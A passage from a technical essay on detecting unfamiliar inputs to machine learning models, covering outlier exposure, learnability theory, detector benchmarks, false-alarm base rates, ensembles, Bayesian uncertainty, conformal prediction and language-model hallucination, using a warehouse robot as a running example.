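Real models show the same conflict. The Mahalanobis distance corresponds to a simple density model of the features. As Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance with a trivial one, this model fitted ImageNet less well but got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. They also tested a modern image generator, the Diffusion Transformer, which did reasonably well at recognising pictures of plants and animals as unfamiliar but failed badly on textures. When they added noise to texture pictures, the generator often restored them accurately, even though it had never trained on them. This ability to handle new images is useful in a generator, but it makes them look familiar to a detector that relies on the generator's error.

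The level of detail the model captures also matters. Suppose half of a collection shows dogs of 1,000 breeds and the other half shows cats of 10 breeds. A model that captures the frequency of every breed gives a typical dog a hundredth of the probability of a typical cat, so a detector that relies on this probability would flag every dog as suspicious. If the aim is to detect animals that are neither dogs nor cats, the model should ignore breeds, but someone has to decide that in advance.

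### Showing the network sample outliers

If the missing information is what unfamiliar inputs look like, the developer can supply some. In outlier exposure, the network trains on a second collection of images that belong to none of its categories, and the loss rewards it for being undecided about them:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\,[\,l(f(x),y)\,] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\,[\,l(f(x'),u)\,]$$

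Here $u$ gives every label the same probability and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second part. The warehouse network might train on photographs of furniture and fruit, with a target output of one third each for "box", "pallet" and "person". Low confidence then becomes a better signal of novelty, because training has deliberately linked it to unfamiliar inputs.

Li and colleagues tried this with a network trained on CIFAR-10, using a varied set of small photographs as outliers. It got better at detecting most of the collections of unfamiliar objects and scenes, but not handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outlier photographs. However, when they tested the network on familiar objects under changed conditions, such as CIFAR-10 images with blur, snow or compression errors, its accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower than after ordinary training. The network had learned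 to make uncertain predictions for a wide range of images, including some it should have labelled correctly. In the warehouse, such a network might detect more cats but no longer recognise a box in poor light.

The developer can also add a category for "anything else", so that the network no longer has to divide all the probability among known labels. Li and colleagues tested this on a network that had to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra category, since these resemble cups. But it couldn't reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

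An extra category is therefore more promising where the outliers are similar to one another, as in some medical tasks. *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy and Ren, 2022) describes a Google system that had to recognise 26 common skin conditions from photographs. The team also had a few pictures each of 199 rare conditions. They trained the system on 68 of these and tested it on 65 others that it had never seen. With all the rare conditions in a single "reject" category, the AUROC was 0.756. It rose to 0.794 when the network learned each rare condition as its own category, along with the broader distinction between common and rare, and the detector added up the probabilities of all the rare ones. Training on some rare conditions thus helped the system to recognise others as rare, but in about one in five pairs of a rare and a common case, it still gave the common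 case the higher probability of being rare.

Sample outliers can also make a detector look much better than it is. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, point out that researchers often fit a detector on some images from an unfamiliar collection and test it on others from the same collection. This guards against memorising individual images, but the detector may have learned to recognise only that collection. Lee and Kang fitted a simple linear rule on the features of trained networks, once with images from the test collection and once with images from all the other collections. For comparison, they calculated a distance-based score that needs no unfamiliar images.

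| AUROC | ImageNet networks | CIFAR-100 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Score that uses no unfamiliar images | 0.891 | 0.808 |
| Rule fitted on the collection used for testing | 0.989 | 0.945 |
| Rule fitted only on other collections | 0.917 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared when the test collection was new to the rule. On CIFAR-100, the fitted rule did worse than the score without any outliers. Lee and Kang found that the common practice of choosing a single constant on a collection reserved for that purpose was harmless. The high scores in the middle row show that the networks' features usually contain enough information to separate any given collection from the familiar images, but the detector has no way to determine which part of that information to use.

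### What theory says about guarantees

Learning theorists have asked whether any method could solve this problem in general. They call a task learnable if some training procedure gets as close as desired to the best achievable result, given enough data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), which builds on a 2022 paper, applies this standard to detectors trained only on familiar inputs.

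They first showed that in every learnable case, a single rule must be the best available on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. This condition fails if the two kinds of input can look the same. If a curled-up cat (unfamiliar) and a crumpled box (familiar) can produce identical images, a rule that accepts such images misses some cats, and a rule that flags them rejects some boxes. The best compromise depends on how common such cats are, which can't be determined from the training data.

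Several impossibility theorems follow. One obstacle is that nothing restricts which unfamiliar inputs might appear. Training on the same boxes produces the same detector, whatever inputs come later. To be useful, the detector must accept boxes it has never seen, so it must accept a range of images around the training examples. Unless the developer can assume something about the unfamiliar inputs, they could fall within that range.

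These results rule out a guarantee for every case, but they don't show that detectors must fail in a particular warehouse. Fang and colleagues say that some conditions of their theorems may not hold in practice, and they offer theoretical support for several existing methods. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. They question the standard of uniform learnability, which requires one fixed amount of data to be enough for every case covered. If the amount can differ from case to case, several of the negative results become positive, and Garov and Chaudhuri provide algorithms for the learnable cases. This is an improvement, but a developer who doesn't know which case applies still can't tell how much data is enough.

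### Near and far

Benchmark results show that similarity matters. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tested a detector built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, on collections from the OpenOOD benchmark. *ICONIC-444* (2026) introduced a collection of 3.1 million images for testing detectors. One of the detectors tested on it, GRAM, looks for unusual correlations between features at several layers of the network.

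| Familiar images | Detector | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | CLIP-based | 0.842 (other objects) | 0.967 (textures) |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP-based | 0.842 (CIFAR-10) | 0.9997 (handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP-based | 0.918 (CIFAR-100) | 1.000 (handwritten digits) |
| ICONIC-444 | GRAM | 0.881 | 0.940 |

GRAM reached 0.9999 on the most dissimilar images in *ICONIC-444*. So current detectors would almost certainly detect scanned digits given to a network that sorts photographs, but they would be far less dependable with an object from a neighbouring category.

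Krumpl and colleagues compared 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50. The type of unfamiliar image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of detector and training method explained another 21%, far more than the choice of either alone. SCALE, which rescales the network's internal signals before computing a score, had the best average rank, but its results varied widely with the training method. GRAM ranked second and was more consistent. Several detectors did best, or nearly so, on the standard version of ResNet-50. Researchers usually develop detectors on that version, which suggests that they had unintentionally adapted their methods to it.

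The same study contains the clearest evidence that a separate detector can measure something confidence does not. Confidence distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones the network had labeled correctly with an AUROC of 0.91, but this fell to 0.68 when the network had labeled the familiar images wrongly. GRAM scored 0.90 in both cases, so it responded to novelty whether or not the network had made a mistake. But GRAM was no better than guessing at finding the network's mistakes on familiar images, where confidence reached 0.85. A developer who wants to catch both novel inputs and ordinary errors would therefore need both signals.

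### Large pretrained models

Broad pretraining improves these detectors, just as it improves confidence scores, so they work best with large models already trained on huge and varied datasets.

Part of this advantage comes from the fact that less is truly new to such a model. Li and colleagues noticed a sudden jump in the detection of ImageNet-OOD among networks that had first trained on ImageNet-21K. The ImageNet-OOD images come from that larger collection, so the networks had already seen objects of those kinds, and only the final list of labels left them out. For a developer this is good news, since it doesn't matter why the detector works. But it gives little assurance about objects that were missing from the larger collection too. Size alone wasn't enough either. Even for the largest model they tested, a linear classifier that had trained on both familiar images and ImageNet-OOD fell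 more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC. (A more flexible classifier might have done somewhat better.)

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large pretrained model that labels more than 91% of ImageNet's test images correctly, and reported the best detector for each unfamiliar collection. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, 1.2% of plant pictures passed as familiar, compared with 16.9% of images from NINCO, a carefully checked collection of other objects, and 33.1% from a set of deliberately similar categories. Choosing the best detector afterwards makes all of these results look better than they would in practice, because a developer has to choose one before the unfamiliar inputs arrive.

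Their own collection was harder still. They took images from ImageNet's test set that a recent review couldn't assign to any of the 1,000 categories, and asked trained annotators to identify what each one showed. A fish called a Denison barb, for example, had originally been labeled an electric ray. This produced 655 images of 522 kinds of things. Even the best detector on EVA02-L accepted 65% of them. The original labelers had mislabeled all of these images, so the result reflects the hardest cases more than what a system would usually meet.

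Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images with text, as CLIP does. With these, a developer can describe possible outliers in words and needs no pictures of them. If $a(x,t)$ measures how well image $x$ fits text $t$, the detector calculates the share of the total that falls on known categories:

$$\text{familiarity}(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{known}} a(x,t)}{\sum_{\text{known}} a(x,t) + \sum_{\text{other}} a(x,t)}$$

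Suppose the warehouse cat scores 3 in total for "box", "pallet" and "person", and 27 for "cat". If "cat" is on the list of other words, the familiarity is 3/(3 + 27), or 10%, and the detector raises an alarm. If the list contains only "balloon" and "umbrella", which together score 0.3, the familiarity is 3/(3 + 0.3), or 91%, and the detector accepts the cat as familiar.

The results depended heavily on the list. The best model accepted 68.9% of the 655 images when the list came from a general dictionary, 51.3% when a language model suggested close relatives of each known category, and 6.0% when the list included the correct names of all 522 kinds. The model could evidently tell nearly all of these objects apart from the known categories once it had the right names to compare them with. But writing that list requires knowing in advance which unfamiliar objects will appear.

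### A narrow task: is this a retina?

Detectors work best when the developer can describe precisely what a valid input looks like. Software that looks for eye disease, for instance, expects a colour photograph of the retina. If somebody uploaded a chest X-ray or a picture of the outside of the eye by mistake, the software would still produce a diagnosis.

*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), by employees of the medical software company VUNO, tested a deep network and a much simpler program as filters for unfamiliar inputs, using about 61,000 images. The simpler program used 39 hand-written measurements, such as how round the bright area is and whether the corners are dark. Both achieved an AUROC of 1.000, even though the images to be rejected included other types of retinal scan as well as brain scans, X-rays and pictures of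 teeth. On low-resolution images, the simpler program took 31 milliseconds per image, about a sixth as long as the deep network.

These results are less independent than they appear. The filters had trained on labeled examples of images to reject, and two sources in the external test, one of skin pictures and one of endoscopy images, are also listed as training sources. Near-perfect performance is still plausible because retinal photographs are round, reddish and dark at the edges, and few other pictures are. A filter can therefore recognise them without learning much about other images.

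The retinal filter also checks only whether an image falls within the conditions the system was designed for, which Hodge and colleagues call its operational design domain. It can't detect when a proper retinal photograph shows a disease that the diagnostic model has never learned, because that photograph is also round, reddish and dark at the edges. A warehouse operator would have trouble building even this kind of filter, since a photograph with a cat in it is still a valid photograph of the warehouse.

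### When novel inputs are rare

Even an excellent detector raises mostly false alarms if novel inputs are rare enough. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of inputs is novel, and that the detector catches a share $t$ of these and wrongly flags a share $f$ of familiar inputs. The probability that an alarm is right is

$$P(\text{novel}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a detector catches 95% of novel inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, which is better than most of the near results above. If one input in 10,000 is novel, the formula gives $0.000095 / 0.05009$, or about 0.0019, so only about one alarm in 530 is correct. If the detector catches just 35% of novel inputs at the same threshold, like the best one for EVA02-L on the hardest collection, about one alarm in 1,430 is correct.

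Novel inputs are not always this rare. Roy and Ren report that in an earlier study of skin conditions, hundreds of rare diseases together made up around 20% of cases. With that share, the same 95% and 5% would make about 83% of alarms right. (Their own detector was well short of such accuracy.)

Whether false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm they do. To compare detectors, Roy and Ren's team assigned a penalty of one point for giving a rare condition a common label and half a point for declining to label a common condition. Among 10,000 skin cases with 2,000 rare ones, the 95% detector would prevent 1,900 penalty points and add 200 for false alarms, assuming that the classifier would otherwise have labeled the common cases correctly. If only one of the 10,000 cases were rare, the detector would prevent about one point and add 250.

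Missing a cat in a warehouse may well be far more serious than stopping needlessly, so half a point is not the right penalty everywhere. At one novel input in 10,000, the detector raises 526 false alarms for every correct one, so it is worth using only if missing one novel input is worse than raising 526 false alarms. That may be true of a machine that could injure someone. But the calculation leaves out the fact that people who have checked several hundred false alarms in a row are likely to become less attentive.

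The developer could raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the detector would then miss more novel inputs. For half of the alarms to be right while the detector still catches 95% of novel inputs, it could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 familiar inputs. Benchmarks that set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images don't test detectors at a false-alarm rate anywhere near this low. By the $3/p$ rule, the developer would need to run the detector on about 31,500 independent familiar images without a false alarm to be 95% sure that it met the requirement.

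## Can ensembles, Bayesian methods or statistical guarantees supply the signal?

Many different networks would fit the same training data about equally well. Their answers have to be similar where there is data but can differ elsewhere. If a developer could compare all of these networks, how much their answers to an input differ might serve as a novelty score, and computing it would not require sample pictures of unfamiliar things.

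### Disagreement where data is missing

In the carton problem, any limit between the longest "small" carton and the shortest "large" one fits the examples. These limits disagree only about cartons whose lengths fall in that gap, where the examples don't determine the answer. They all classify a three-metre carton as "large", even though no example was longer than one metre, so disagreement doesn't reveal every unfamiliar input.

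Bayesian methods turn this idea into a calculation. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible weights $\theta$, and shift probability towards weights that fit the data $D$. The result is the posterior, $p(\theta \mid D)$. To predict a label $y$, they average over it:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta$$

The entropy $H$ of a prediction measures how spread out its probabilities are. It is 0 if one label has all the probability and 1 bit if two labels share it equally. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

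$$H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\bigr) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\bigr] + I(y;\theta \mid x, D)$$

The first part is the average uncertainty of the individual models. It estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity that more data can't remove. The second part, the mutual information, measures how much the models disagree and estimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two equally probable networks choose between "box" and "pallet".

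| Image | Probability of "box" in each network | Total entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous pallet | 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Strange object | 99%, 1% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Cat that resembles a box | 97%, 97% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |

The averaged confidence is 50% for both the pallet and the strange object, so the only way to distinguish them is to check whether the two networks disagree. This check misses the error on the cat because both networks make the same mistake.

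### Gaussian processes, ensembles and dropout

A Gaussian process assigns probabilities directly to functions instead of to weights. The developer first chooses a kernel $k(x,x')$, a formula for how closely the outputs at two inputs should be related, which usually falls with distance. Conditioning on the training data then gives an average prediction and a variance for every input. With a single training example $x_1$, a kernel that equals 1 at distance zero, and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the variance is

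$$\text{Var}(x) = 1 - \frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{1+\sigma^2}$$

For the common kernel $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance, and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the variance is 0.01 at the example, 0.64 at a distance of 1 and almost 1 at a distance of 3. The variance rises with distance, as a novelty signal should, but how fast it rises depends on the kernel. If the developer assumes that outputs change ten times as slowly, the variance at a distance of 3 is only 0.10.

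Choosing a kernel for photographs is hard because moving a box slightly changes many pixels but not the label. The exact calculation also requires a table with a row and a column for every training example. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tried faster approximations in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* but found them hard to train on 37 million examples of online advertising data or on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. A compromise called SNGP replaces a network's last layer with a Gaussian process and constrains the earlier layers so that distances between features roughly reflect distances between inputs.

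Deep ensembles are a simpler method, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell presented as an alternative to Bayesian methods in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). The developer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights, averages their probabilities and measures how much their predictions differ. Each network is one of many that could fit the data, and there is no guarantee that a few of them will cover the range of possible predictions.

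Dropout sampling needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, and developers normally disable it once training ends. Dropout sampling leaves it on, runs the same image through the network perhaps twenty times, and treats variation in the outputs as disagreement. *VOLTA* (2026) cites an interpretation of both ensembles and dropout sampling as simple variants of Bayesian inference. However, the dropout samples share one set of trained weights, so they explore fewer alternatives than separately trained networks.

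### From the 2019 comparison to current benchmarks

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of such methods under growing distribution shift. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. As the distortion increased, every method became less accurate and less well calibrated. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images but poorly on heavily distorted ones. Ensembles of ten networks performed best under distortion, and most of the gain came from the first five. Five is still standard practice, according to *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026). Doubling a network's filters didn't help under medium or strong distortion, so the advantage of ensembles didn't come simply from having more weights.

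The same comparison also tested digit classifiers on pictures of letters, which fit none of the labels. Most methods still gave confident answers. Variational inference, which learns an average and a spread for each weight, gave the least confident answers on the letters but was also the least accurate on ordinary digits.

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) followed the protocol of Ovadia and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and confirmed both the strength of ensembles, which did best throughout, and the effect of shift. Under the strongest distortions, the accuracy of a network with dropout sampling fell from 93.6% to 57.8%, and its calibration error rose from 2 to 25 percentage points.

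In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared more than twenty methods of representing uncertainty. These are the AUROCs for some of them, with each method's estimate of epistemic uncertainty as the novelty score.

| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
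| Bayesian neural network | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

The credal wrapper uses the same ten networks as the ensemble but measures their disagreement differently. For each label, it takes the lowest and highest probabilities from the ten networks as limits. Its score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among all distributions within those limits. The method requires no extra training, and in some columns it improves results about as much as the ensemble does.

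But the benefit is small. Even the credal wrapper ranks a familiar ImageNet image as more novel than an unfamiliar near one in a fifth of pairs, and training the ensemble took about 25 hours, compared with 3 for a single network. The ImageNet figures may understate what ensembles can do, because the ten networks started from existing ImageNet weights and were probably more alike than if each had started from scratch. On CIFAR-10, where the networks started from scratch, the ensemble improved detection of near images somewhat more than on ImageNet. Dropout sampling, the Bayesian neural network and SNGP did no better than the single network in nearly every comparison.

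Whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs also depends on the network's design. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) applied dropout sampling, and a variant that skips whole layers, to programs that locate objects in photographs, then tested them on drawings, tattoos and other abstract images. On tattoos, Faster R-CNN's detection score fell by about 76%, and its average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, nearly doubled from 0.80 to 1.57. RT-DETRx's score fell by about 69%, but its entropy hardly changed, so an operator monitoring it would have had little warning of the failure.

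### Uncertainty about the answer or about the input

Some of the weakness comes from using epistemic uncertainty to detect novelty, which it doesn't quite measure. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that mutual information and similar measures estimate regret, the part of a model's expected loss that the best possible predictor would avoid. The best novelty score, by contrast, is the density ratio from Bayes' rule, which doesn't depend on the labels. A bright green box that the network labels correctly is new but causes little regret, while a familiar kind of image that the network has learned badly causes a lot.

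Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen methods on CIFAR-10 images that about fifty people each had labeled. They treated the spread of those labels as the true probabilities, which let them calculate the regret of each prediction. They ranked the methods by how well their scores identified regret and again by how well they detected unfamiliar images. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for near images and 0.04 for far ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlations were higher, 0.64 and 0.47, on a task of estimating ages from photographs of faces. Depending on the task, a method that is good at finding avoidable errors may therefore be poor at detecting unfamiliar images.

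The choice of uncertainty measure also matters. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs more reliably than two other measures for networks trained on CIFAR-10, but cautions that this result may change with the kind of shift.

### When the model represents what is new

An example with two weights shows when the signal appears. Let a model compute $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ stands for "box-shaped" and $x_2$ for "furry". Each weight has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the observations contain noise of variance 1. After observing inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, now meaning whole inputs rather than single features, Bayesian linear regression gives the weights the covariance matrix

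$$\Sigma = \Bigl(I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top\Bigr)^{-1}$$

and the variance of the model's prediction at an input $x$, leaving out the noise, is $x^\top \Sigma\, x$. Suppose that all the training data consists of 99 observations at the input (1, 0). The matrix in brackets then has 1 + 99 = 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so $\Sigma$ has 0.01 and 1. The variance at the familiar input (1, 0) has fallen from 1 to 0.01, while at the new input (0, 1) it is still 1. More observations at (1, 0) would only widen this gap.

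If we remove the second feature, the model computes $w_1x_1$. For the input (0, 1), it multiplies an uncertain weight by zero, so the prediction and its variance are both 0. The new input now has a lower variance than the one the model has observed 99 times. A box-shaped, furry cat, (1, 1), has a variance of 1.01 in the full model but 0.01 in the reduced one, the same as an ordinary box. Exact Bayesian calculation doesn't prevent this, because no hypothesis in the reduced model uses fur. Bayesian detectors can therefore fail because of the same feature overlap that makes distance-based detectors fail.

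### Does more familiar data make the signal worse?

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty becomes worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as a model receives more familiar data. With infinite data, they reason, the posterior over the weights contracts to a single point and epistemic uncertainty vanishes. A test that uses low epistemic uncertainty to identify familiar inputs would then label every input familiar, including those unlike the training data.

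To illustrate this, they took the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and trained only a new last layer to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. They gave its weights a prior and used the Laplace approximation, which approximates the posterior by a Gaussian distribution. As they added training images, the posterior contracted, and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse until it was close to that of an ordinary network with a single set of weights.

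A defender of Bayesian methods can reply that the posterior need not contract in every direction. In the example with fur, even infinitely many observations at (1, 0) leave the variance at (0, 1) unchanged, because they contain no information about $w_2$. Infinite data determines a model's answers on the kinds of input it contains, but a flexible model's answers can still vary on other kinds.

That reply may not apply to the last-layer experiment, because the features of real images all vary a little, so familiar data gradually determines every weight. We can add this variation to the example by making half of the familiar inputs (1, 0.1) and half (1, −0.1). The variance at the new input (0, 1) now shrinks too, but so does the variance at familiar inputs.

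| Observations | Variance, familiar | Variance, new | New ÷ familiar | The same ratio with noise included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.50 | 34 | 1.48 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0099 | 50 | 1.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 0.0001 | 50 | 1.0001 |

AUROC depends only on how a score ranks inputs, so a detector that used the epistemic variance alone would lose nothing from the additional data. If the score also includes noise, the noise soon swamps the difference. Li and colleagues displayed the highest class probability in their experiment, which mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, so their result may partly reflect the choice of score. (Linear regression is only an analogy for a classifier, and in practice a difference of 0.0001 could easily disappear in the errors of an approximation.)

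Experiments don't settle whether Bayesian methods help most when data is scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, found that Bayesian scores beat the corresponding non-Bayesian ones with at most 5,000 training images. This fits the claim but doesn't show that the advantage disappears with more data. On ImageNet, with over a million training images, the ensemble tested by Hofman and colleagues still beat the single network, though only slightly on unfamiliar images that resembled the training data.

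So the claim goes too far as a general rule. But Li and colleagues are right that the posterior describes uncertainty about labels, and that no amount of familiar data makes a model represent what is new. Ensembles may also fail to flag an unfamiliar input. The results of Kang and colleagues suggest that all ten members might give the same default answer, in which case their mutual information would be zero.

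### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns the output of any trained model into a set of labels and guarantees how often that set contains the right one. It requires no prior, and the model's probabilities don't need to be correct.

The developer sets aside $n$ labeled examples that played no part in training and computes for each a score $s(x,y)$ of how badly the correct label fits, such as one minus the probability that the network gave it. To allow an error rate of $\alpha$, the developer sorts these scores and chooses as the threshold $q$ the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label that scores at most $q$:

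$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le q\,\}, \qquad P\bigl(y \in C(x)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

With 99 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, $q$ is the 90th smallest score. The guarantee requires the examples and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. Independent samples from one distribution are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, and ignoring ties, the new case's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking from smallest to largest, and it is at or below $q$ if it takes one of the first 90.

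Suppose $q$ is 0.6, so the set includes every label with a probability of at least 40%. The ambiguous pallet, with about half the probability on each of two labels, gets the set {box, pallet}. The cat, with 97% on "box", gets {box}, which looks like complete certainty. The guarantee doesn't apply to the cat, because the cat didn't come from the distribution that produced the calibration examples, and its correct label isn't among the available ones. Even for exchangeable inputs, the guarantee holds only on average across inputs. If one image in 100 showed a cat during both calibration and use, the method could miss every cat and still cover 90% of all images.

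### Conformal thresholds as a novelty alarm

Developers can also apply the method directly to a novelty score. They compute $S(x)$ for 99 familiar images and raise an alarm if a new image scores above the 95th smallest value. As long as new familiar images are exchangeable with the calibration images, each has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. To meet the rare-cat calculation's limit of one false alarm in 10,500, developers would need at least 10,499 calibration images and would use the highest score as the threshold. This is fewer than the 31,500 needed for 95% confidence in a particular threshold, because the conformal guarantee averages over all the calibration sets they could have drawn.

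The guarantee covers only false alarms. The share of novel inputs detected depends entirely on the score. For example, a cat that scores lower than most boxes does not trigger the alarm.

Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, built such an alarm for a walking robot that reads gauges. They trained one model to predict the next frame of videos in which the robot viewed a gauge correctly, and another on videos of known failures, such as an obstructed needle. They set each model's conformal threshold using its own calibration videos, 45 of successes and 37 of failures. The system classified a new video as an anomaly, a third category beyond the usual success and failure, if it exceeded both thresholds. It distinguished the three categories with over 90% accuracy.

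However, the test included only 53 anomalous videos of shadows, glare and blur, all recorded at two sites within a month. Ho and colleagues don't claim the conformal guarantee, because they couldn't assume that calibration and test videos were exchangeable. They warn that changes in the environment or worn hardware can make old thresholds misleading.

### What weighted and adaptive versions need instead

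Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the assumption of exchangeability with knowledge of how the inputs have shifted. It weights the calibration examples just as the earlier correction for night-time images weighted the training examples, then sets the threshold using the examples' weights instead of their number. The method suits covariate shift because it requires the relation between inputs and correct labels to stay the same.

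The method also counts the new image, placing its weight above all the calibration scores. With 99 calibration images, a new night-time image with a weight of 50 would hold about a third of the total weight. That exceeds the 10% limit for 90% coverage, so the method has to list every label. The developer would need about 450 calibration images to get a more useful answer.

The weight for an image of a cat is infinite, so the method would list all three labels for it too. That could serve as a warning, but the developer would first have to know the weight, and estimating it for an unfamiliar image is much the same problem as detecting that the image is unfamiliar.

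Adaptive conformal prediction, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, needs no such ratio. It adjusts the allowed error rate after each prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the correct label and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001. If $\alpha_t$ starts at the target, the share of misses over 10,000 predictions is certain to be within about 0.9 percentage points of 10%, however the inputs change. This guarantee requires that a set of all labels always contains the correct one.

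We can still infer little about any single input from the long-run average, since a run of needlessly large sets can offset a cluster of misses. The update also requires the correct label after every prediction. A service that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand can check the actual demand a day later, but a warehouse robot that labels a cat "box" and drives on never receives the correct label, so it can't compute $\text{err}_t$.

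## Do large language models know when a question lies outside what they learned?

The warehouse network can only output "box", "pallet" or "person", but a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write any sentence, including "I don't know". It could therefore flag unfamiliar questions without a separate detector, if it wrote "I don't know" at the right times. Experiments suggest that models contain usable information about the limits of what they learned, but often answer questions beyond those limits anyway.

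### What "outside" means when nobody can see the data

Anyone can check that CIFAR-10 contains no house numbers. But most developers of language models don't publish the enormous text collections they train on, so outsiders can't check whether a question or its answer was included. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" as an example of a question that may be unlikely in the training data, though it is an old riddle and could just as well appear there many times.

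Specific gaps are easier to name. The training text may mention a fact only once or never, such as the birthday of someone who isn't famous. An event may have happened after the cutoff, the date when the text collection ends. Or the task may be unfamiliar, like a game whose rules nobody has written down.

Some of these gaps can't be detected from the question alone. An unknown name can be a clue that the model lacks the answer, but "Who is the prime minister of Japan?" looks the same before and after a change of government. Only the right answer changes. This is a concept shift, which a signal for unfamiliar inputs can't catch. To catch it, the model would have to take into account that prime ministers change and that its data is old.

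### Why a base model invents birthdays

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a collection of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to give more helpful and accurate answers, often by rewarding good ones. Adam Kalai and colleagues, who work mostly at OpenAI, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

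To explain them, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with recognising one. Take a set of plausible statements, of which $|V|$ are valid and $|E|$ are errors. A quiz draws half of its statements from the distribution behind the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and picks the other half at random from the errors. The base model takes the quiz by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$. If it misjudges a share $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of the quiz (short for "is it valid"), then the share of errors in the text it generates is at least

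$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Suppose the only topic is the birthday of a person missing from the training sample, and the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Since 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364, the model rejects every date and gets the true half of the quiz wrong. With $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 1/2$ and $\delta = 0$, the formula gives $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, which matches the error rate of a random guess, wrong in 364 cases out of 365, to one decimal place.

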